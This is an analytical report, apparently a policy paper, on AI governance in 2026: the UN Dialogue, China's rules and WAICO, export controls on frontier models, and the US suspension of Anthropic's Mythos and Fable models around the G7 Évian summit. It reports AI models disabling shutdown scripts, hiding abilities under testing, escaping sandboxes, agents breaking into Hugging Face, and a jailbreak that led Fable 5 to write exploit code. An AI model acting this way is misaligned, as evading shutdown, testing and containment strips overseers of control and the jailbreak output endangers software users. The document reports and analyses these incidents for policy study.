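The United States stayed away when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta attended, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It did send a senior adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. The ambassador also said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides",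 according to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That is an appealing offer to a government that relies on free Chinese models. China is also founding its own world AI organisation.

Much of the disagreement in Geneva was about priorities. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Putting capacity-building first is reasonable for a country with few data centres and no frontier developer. It also explains why a conference of 163 delegations spent so little effort on testing frontier models.

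The Dialogue ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging: AI has great promise if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. According to CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had asked for the summary to include red lines, among them a ban on AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The four points include no bans.

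The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. The founding resolution requires its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, to hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. Governments will have to negotiate wording, which they avoided in Geneva. The New York meeting may also be the last Dialogue, since the General Assembly has not yet decided whether either body will continue.

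### Do more members mean weaker promises?

The summit texts only partly support the common assumption among diplomats that wider participation gives an agreement more legitimacy but less substance.

| Text | Who backed it | China | US | UK | Furthest promise on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Identify risks and "as appropriate act" |
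| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Support safety institutes and link them |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes | Develop shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Yes | No | No | None beyond noting earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

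Bletchley and New Delhi fit the theory best. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophe, while the New Delhi text, with three times as many countries, did not contain the word "risk". Seoul is evidence against the theory, because 27 ministers made a more specific promise there than ten leaders had made the day before. Paris does not fit well either. The absence of the United States and Britain could have made it easier for the others to agree on something stronger about frontier models, but they did not.

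Other things changed as the group grew. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the United States elected a government hostile to global rules for AI, and the hosts moved the agenda from safety to growth and access. There are too few texts to tell how much of the weakening came from the number of signatures. I would not attribute most of it to that, since a single government's refusal can strip a text of as much substance as sixty new members can.

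China signed the three texts that contained no threshold, no testing scheme and no obligation to let anyone inspect a model. It did not join the Seoul ministers' agreement, the testing group at Bletchley or the network of institutes, though it may not have been invited to the last two. No summit has yet produced a specific promise about frontier models that both China and the United States accepted.

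Wide membership gave the UN's efforts some legitimacy. The UN panel's report cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries have little reason to respect rules they didn't help write, and in Geneva many of them had a say for the first time. But this legitimacy has not changed the policy of the United States, which has the most frontier developers and lost the vote on the panel by 117 to 2.

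## China's rules and its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization

China had binding rules for generative AI before the EU finished its AI law, but most of them concern what chatbots tell the public. Rules aimed at the dangers that worry the G7, such as cyber attacks and loss of control, began to appear in 2026, and the two strictest are still drafts. In July 2026 China also founded an international organisation for AI, based in Shanghai.

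### What developers must do at home

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment mostly covers the training data and the model's output, for example whether it generates material that the authorities consider a threat to the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a developer has not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover internal development and testing before release.

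China has no general AI law. A Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research into one, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it added no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

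The regulator has relied more on technical standards, which it can update every year. The main document on frontier risks is a safety framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the regulator's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, described loss of control as a possible future risk in which AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden jump in intelligence.

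TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes reports that models have already disabled shutdown scripts, hidden their abilities when they recognised a test, and broken out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. Burnham told the British parliament something similar eleven weeks later. But the framework is guidance, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority.

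China's regulators have gone furthest on AI agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

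| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules | Binding since August 2023 | Content and training data |
| Labelling rules | Binding since September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content |
| Guidelines on agents | Issued in May 2026 | Security and loss of control |
| Safety framework 3.0 | Guidance, September 2026 | All risks, including loss of control |
| Agent safety standard | Being drafted; would be mandatory | Security and loss of control |
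| Export controls on AI | Draft; registration binding since 16 October 2026 | Advanced models, cyber abilities, protection of technology |

### Export controls on the most capable models

China's trade rules are the closest it has come to setting a condition on releasing a dangerous model. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement of 16 October, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance. Two days after the comment period closed, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) still described the list as a draft.

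Six of the 23 technologies would be banned from export. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, they include AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) or copying itself. Some of the bans depend on whether the AI is used against sensitive targets such as critical infrastructure, so it is unclear how they would apply to a general-purpose model with these abilities.

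The other 17 would need a licence. They include the weights and other core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four Chinese models had passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. The third is the hardest to predict, because the draft does not specify a ranking body and rankings often disagree.

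The exceptions greatly weaken these thresholds as a limit on open-weight releases. In a statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, granted more or less on filing. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which ChinaTalk pointed out gives companies a reason to rush models out before the rules become final. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model over the internet, without receiving the weights, would not need a licence.

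The ministry says it aims to keep AI under human control and to stop non-state actors from using it against critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk interpreted the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. The cyber controls fit the ministry's explanation better.

### What Chinese developers publish

Outsiders know less about dangerous-capability testing at Chinese companies than at the leading American ones, partly because the three Chinese signatories in Seoul did not publish their promised frameworks in 2025. China Daily reported that seventeen Chinese companies have made separate voluntary commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China.

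Much of the published testing comes from outside the companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites developers to register for safety assessments. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A few months earlier, in a report described in *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority and found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks.

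Concordia AI monitors 15 Chinese and Western developers, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled.

Some companies became more careful during 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records that Zhipu released GLM 5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyber attacks, and ByteDance set up a safety department. Staging helps only if the developer can still stop the release after an early stage, and staging did not prevent the Firefox case.

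Kimi K3 illustrates the danger of finding problems late. In August, a month after its release, the model got around a sandbox at Britain's AISI, The Standard reported. American models have also escaped test environments, but their developers can withdraw them. Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3 because it is an open model, a weakness of such models that TC260 acknowledges in its framework.

### From the 2023 initiative to a new organisation

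President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing that matches the level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. China has since kept both the safety proposals and the objections to restrictions.

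The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 added practical detail on computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common standards, risk testing and the sharing of information about threats. Like the initiative, it sets no limit on what a developer may build. China released it at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University.

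Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reported that WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and outside the UN system. Its separation from the UN is slightly awkward for the Chinese government, which wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, although Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The founding members include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. None of the members named in Chinese reports of the signing belongs to the G7.

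WAICO's aims are broad. Under the agreement, it will promote cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no power to inspect models or bind companies, no budget and no date for the agreement to take effect. WAICO has a legal text and a headquarters, both of which the G7 lacks, but there is no public sign yet that it could check anything.

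In the short term, members can expect help with using AI. The day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The Commerce Ministry has since promised easier exports of controlled technology to WAICO members for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. This resembles the American "trusted partners" scheme, since both governments would restrict a technology and then offer better access to countries in their group. The Chinese offer is probably more useful than the American one to a government that ranked capacity-building first in Geneva.

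### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

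The question put to Guo covered both a slowdown and fears that a Chinese lead would endanger the world, and the American executives' calls to slow down came with demands for tighter curbs on Chinese developers, as Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported. Chinese state media focused on those demands. China Daily called the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and compared their plan to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

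The next day Guo was milder. Guo said in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, but that no country or company could find the solution alone. TC260 had published its warning about self-improving AI on the same day as the first, harsher reply. Beijing therefore rejected a slowdown led by American companies while accepting much of the reasoning behind it. It has not said what kind of slowdown, if any, it would accept. The American government did not offer one, since President Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax" that same Monday.

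### Why a G7-only rule would leak

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that such models were widely used across the American economy but hard to track.

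Their case studies are the best evidence. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which assist in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on each of 25 families of Chinese models it had deployed. Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because they downloaded the weights and ran them on computers other than the developers' own.

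The committees also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reported that 60% of the American traffic OpenRouter handled in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines, which makes Chinese models look less common than they are, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which has the opposite effect. Chinese models are popular because American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

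The chairs compare this to Huawei, whose equipment American networks adopted because it was cheap and later had to remove at great expense. The comparison only partly works, because a company can run a downloaded model on American servers with no connection to its maker, which the committees accept greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. Changing models is also easier than replacing telephone masts. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one deeply embedded model but could switch away from most of the others. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Uren found the report vague about specific security risks and thought the bigger danger was that American developers would lose the market.

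If the G7 required its own companies to pass a test before releasing a model with strong cyber abilities, people in G7 countries could still download a comparable Chinese model some months later. Governments could forbid its use, and Airbnb would comply, but a criminal group would not. The adoption figures are therefore more useful for judging the politics of such a rule than its effect on security. Companies that save a great deal of money with Chinese models will resist a ban on them, and American developers will object to waiting for a test when cheaper rivals do not have to.

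A G7-only rule would still give governments and software companies time to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. Outbreaks are harder to prepare for, because protecting the world's population is harder than updating software. The benefit also shrinks whenever Chinese developers catch up.

The chairs' main remedy is a national programme for American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training. This could win customers back from Alibaba and Moonshot, but it would not close the leak. It would also add to the number of capable models that nobody can recall, unless they were tested before release and a failed test could block it. Open models have defensive uses too. When OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to analyse the intrusion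 because the more restricted American models were less useful.

### A safety policy or a bid for influence?

The best evidence that Beijing takes the risks seriously is in its domestic documents. TC260 wrote about loss of control two years before Amodei's call, in a framework for Chinese companies. Agent developers face growing demands, and the draft export bans would apply to Chinese technology. China also has an ordinary security reason to care. In September its state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The G7 allies have the same worry about attackers using those models.

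Official documents also contain evidence of a bid for influence. TC260's list of AI safety risks includes export controls by "individual countries", so by its definition an American chip ban is a safety risk. Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI in the speech that launched WAICO. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) linked cheap open models to China's attempt to become a rule-setter, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argued that such models spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. The House chairs go further and call open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent. Their evidence of state support is relevant, but a company with few chips and little name recognition abroad has good commercial reasons to give its models away even without state instruction.

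Both motives are probably real, and they usually favour the same policies. Beijing gives up nothing by warning about loss of control or by supporting an organisation that trains officials in Ethiopia. The motives conflict over open-weight models, where safety would require China to give up some of its influence. China has not yet had to make that choice. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concluded that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

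The most telling evidence would be a Chinese model that the government kept from release because of a dangerous ability. Safety would be the likelier motive if nobody could get the weights, but protecting technology would be likelier if Chinese users could still get them and only foreigners could not. The export rules will offer an early sign once they are final, since an automatic licence that officials never refuse would be a formality.

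WAICO's first budget will also be informative, especially how it divides money between testing models and providing training and infrastructure. So will the terms China attaches to cooperation. If Beijing offered to share test results or warn of accidents without asking for chips in return, the offer would be hard to explain as a bid for relief from technology controls. The same would be true if China let foreign testers examine a Chinese model before its release, which no American developer is required to allow either.

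## Claude Mythos, the US access ban and the Evian summit

A government can force a company to switch off a closed model even after its release. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off both worldwide. The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Évian, so the other members had to respond to a US decision about specific models.

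The case began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing; US officials warn the heads of large banks |
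| 15 April | G7 finance chiefs discuss the need for an international framework for AI |
| 18–19 May | G7 finance ministers meet in Paris and give their cyber experts more work on frontier models |
| 27 May | G7 cybersecurity agencies meet in Paris |
| 2 June | President Trump issues an order on voluntary testing; Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
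| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet in Évian |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What Mythos could do, and who could use it

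Anthropic attributes the model's cyber abilities to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find weak points in it. By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. These are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

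Frank Elderson, who helps to lead banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), called Mythos a "game-changer" in a 13 May interview, the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). Elderson gave three reasons. Mythos could find and exploit flaws without human help, much faster than earlier tools. It could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which had previously taken a team of experts several days. It could also work out what a published fix repaired and build an attack on systems that had not installed it yet, in hours instead of weeks. Elderson was relying on other people's accounts, because banks in the euro area had no access to the model.

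For countries without access, the most worrying ability was turning software fixes into attacks. When an American company repairs its software, an attacker can use the repair to find the flaw, then target any organisation that is slow to install the fix. Elderson expected such abilities to spread soon. GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into attacks in October, six months after Anthropic's announcement.

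Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

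A good argument for starting with these companies was that banks and hospitals everywhere use software from Microsoft, Apple and the Linux community, so a repair made in the United States also protects people in Germany or Japan. But such repairs don't protect software that a bank has written for itself. In May, Insurance Journal (2026) cited a Reuters report that large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found in their systems. Their European competitors could not use Mythos to check their own systems.

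### How finance ministries and central banks reacted

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to make sure they understood the danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

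Finance officials from other countries heard about the model in detail a week later, when they came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva had already warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks of AI, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026). Canadian finance minister François-Philippe Champagne wanted to raise Mythos with other ministers. On 15 April the G7 finance chiefs discussed the need for an international institution or framework to govern AI but left the next steps unclear, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*.

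The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, began collecting information about Mythos from its members that week. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, said there was no immediate attack or crisis. Claims Journal (2026) also reported concern at the FSB meeting that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had so little access.

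Access varied widely between allies. By mid-April Anthropic was ready to offer Mythos to British banks. A month later euro area banks still had no access, and Elderson told them that this was no excuse for waiting. He said they should search for flaws with the AI tools they already had and fix minor ones immediately rather than in the next routine update. On 27 May the ECB held an online meeting about the threat, according to The Star's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026). George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the European Commission and EU governments offering them the company's own defensive tools, Payment Expert (2026) reported.

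The G7 finance ministers discussed access to Mythos at a closed lunch in Paris on 18 May. Japan's minister, Satsuki Katayama, described part of the discussion in *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Financial Services Agency of Japan, 2026). Katayama had asked for access among like-minded countries and a united response to any attack, with decisions by the Évian summit. She said Bessent explained the American position in detail and nobody was particularly negative about widening access. Japan had already discussed the subject directly with the United States and expected to get some access, possibly through Glasswing. Allies therefore seemed to have the best chance of getting access by dealing directly with the American government.

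The ministers did not mention access in their communiqué (G7, 2026). They gave the G7 Cyber Expert Group, an existing body of financial officials, the extra task of mapping AI's risks and opportunities and, "where appropriate", improving information sharing. According to the US Treasury, the group had recently run an exercise with finance ministries, central banks and supervisors that simulated a large cyber attack on all the G7 countries at once. The exercise was useful preparation for responding to an attack, but it could not help a bank find its own flaws before an attack.

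The G7 set up no new working group for Mythos in either the finance ministers' or the leaders' text. Besides the finance experts, it had a Cybersecurity Working Group of national agencies, which dates from 2024 (ANSSI, *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*). The agencies met on 27 May. In its declaration, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recognised that AI could now help people find vulnerabilities and recommended fixing the most critical ones first. It planned to meet again in the autumn.

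### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released its next generation of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block anything resembling help with an attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

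At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give access to either model to any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

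Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licences for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic under export law. It used an "is informed" letter, a tool for telling a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for something. Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

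- Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under its export regulations, it can require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both provisions were awkward to apply here. The military-intelligence rule covers named countries, but the order covered all foreigners, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power.

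Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point by describing what happens when someone uses the model. The user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. Under the rules, a "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but the department had previously interpreted "release" to mean revealing the technology itself.

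The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reverse-engineering a finished program, which the rules do not treat as an export. The comparison probably understates the danger, since Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Still, the law was poorly suited to the ban. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a software company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

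### How strong was the security case?

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), an article based on a Reuters report. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. It made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

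The government had reason to take this seriously. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5, which anyone could use, from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also accepted that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole range of dangerous behaviour. Three days after the launch, officials could not be sure how much the Amazon technique could unlock. Switching off a model for two weeks is expensive but reversible, unlike a successful attack on a power grid. Even the worldwide scope had some logic, since a Russian officer could open an account through a company in an allied country. Mayer Brown criticised the legal reasoning but found that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

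Later evidence was much less alarming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests of other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If this is right, the ban kept nothing from the Chinese government that it could not get at home. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

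Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It had received only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

The allies complained instead that their banks and network operators had done nothing wrong, and that the order treated a hospital in Lyon as the same risk as an intelligence officer in Moscow. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards, yet British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

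A short suspension was defensible while experts examined the Amazon report. Barring every foreigner was harder to defend, because the government could have exempted organisations it had already vetted. It did so two weeks later, though at first only for American organisations.

### What the leaders agreed in Évian

The G7 leaders adopted nine statements unanimously at the summit, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, as Emmanuel Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, listed them. None was devoted to AI. Frontier models got one paragraph in the economic statement, G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), in which the leaders made three requests:

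1. Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, including its effects on productivity and jobs.
2. The Cyber Expert Group should, "as appropriate", share more information and identify best practices.
3. Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with other relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

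The request to the Cyber Expert Group repeated the finance ministers' communiqué of four weeks earlier almost word for word. The main addition was bringing technology companies into the financial discussions, which made sense given how much more they knew. The leaders set no deadline and did not mention Mythos, the American order or access for allies. Katayama had hoped in May that experts and deputies would use the month before the summit to work out concrete measures, but the text contained none.

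Macron gave the press a more ambitious account. He said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about threats, and that ministers would finalise it in September. This was his own description of the conversation, and the other leaders had not formally endorsed it. The ministers met in October instead and issued no joint statement.

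The G7 Research Group (2026), which tracks the G7's promises, thought that the substance of the summit's digital commitments made up for their small number. That assessment is generous on frontier AI. The group's better evidence is the lunch on the last day, when the heads of several leading AI companies joined G7 leaders in a working session for the first time.

### What the executives and leaders wanted

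The lunch on 17 June was closed to the press. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta attended. So did the heads of smaller companies from the other G7 countries, including Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Japan's Sakana AI and Germany's Black Forest Labs, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

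Altman made the most specific proposal, an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing models, provide impartial expert analysis of their abilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that the United States might lead it. Altman also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) noted that this quote comes from excerpts OpenAI released.

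Amodei, whose newest models were offline at the time, urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI, meaning that democracies should stay united against authoritarian governments. Hassabis joined the other two in asking Western powers to cooperate so that democracies would keep their lead, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

The American research institute Brookings saw a business motive behind the offer of standards, since companies would like to avoid different rules in every country. It considered the motive legitimate and advised the G7 to accept the standards but make them enforceable. That is the right response to Altman's proposal, because without enforcement the standards would be voluntary, like the Hiroshima code, though with better tests.

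Macron wanted the Americans to make Mythos more widely available. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if the supply could stop at any moment, Japan Today reported. He agreed that authoritarian regimes must not get hold of frontier models, but thought that cutting off other democracies was the wrong way to prevent that. As a first step, he wanted government agencies to cooperate directly on security, according to Newsday (2026).

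Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory. She praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best ones safely, because their financial systems were connected. "We test planes before flying them," she said, according to Reuters. She suggested that the EU and the United States could lead on AI safety as they had in aviation. The Greek news site To Manifesto reported that she also wanted the best European and American laboratories to work together on AI for healthcare and industry. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU deliberately avoided a quarrel over the ban. This was probably sensible for a buyer with no comparable model of its own, but it meant the American government faced few diplomatic consequences for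 the order.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was also in Évian. His finance minister had raised Mythos in April, and his government wanted a permanent institution, a Technology Stability Board, to deal with such risks.

Macron and the American executives all described the problem as one of democracies against authoritarian states. Given that view, it was natural that Chinese developers were not at the lunch, but their absence left their open-weight models outside any standard that such a forum might set.

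### How the ban ended

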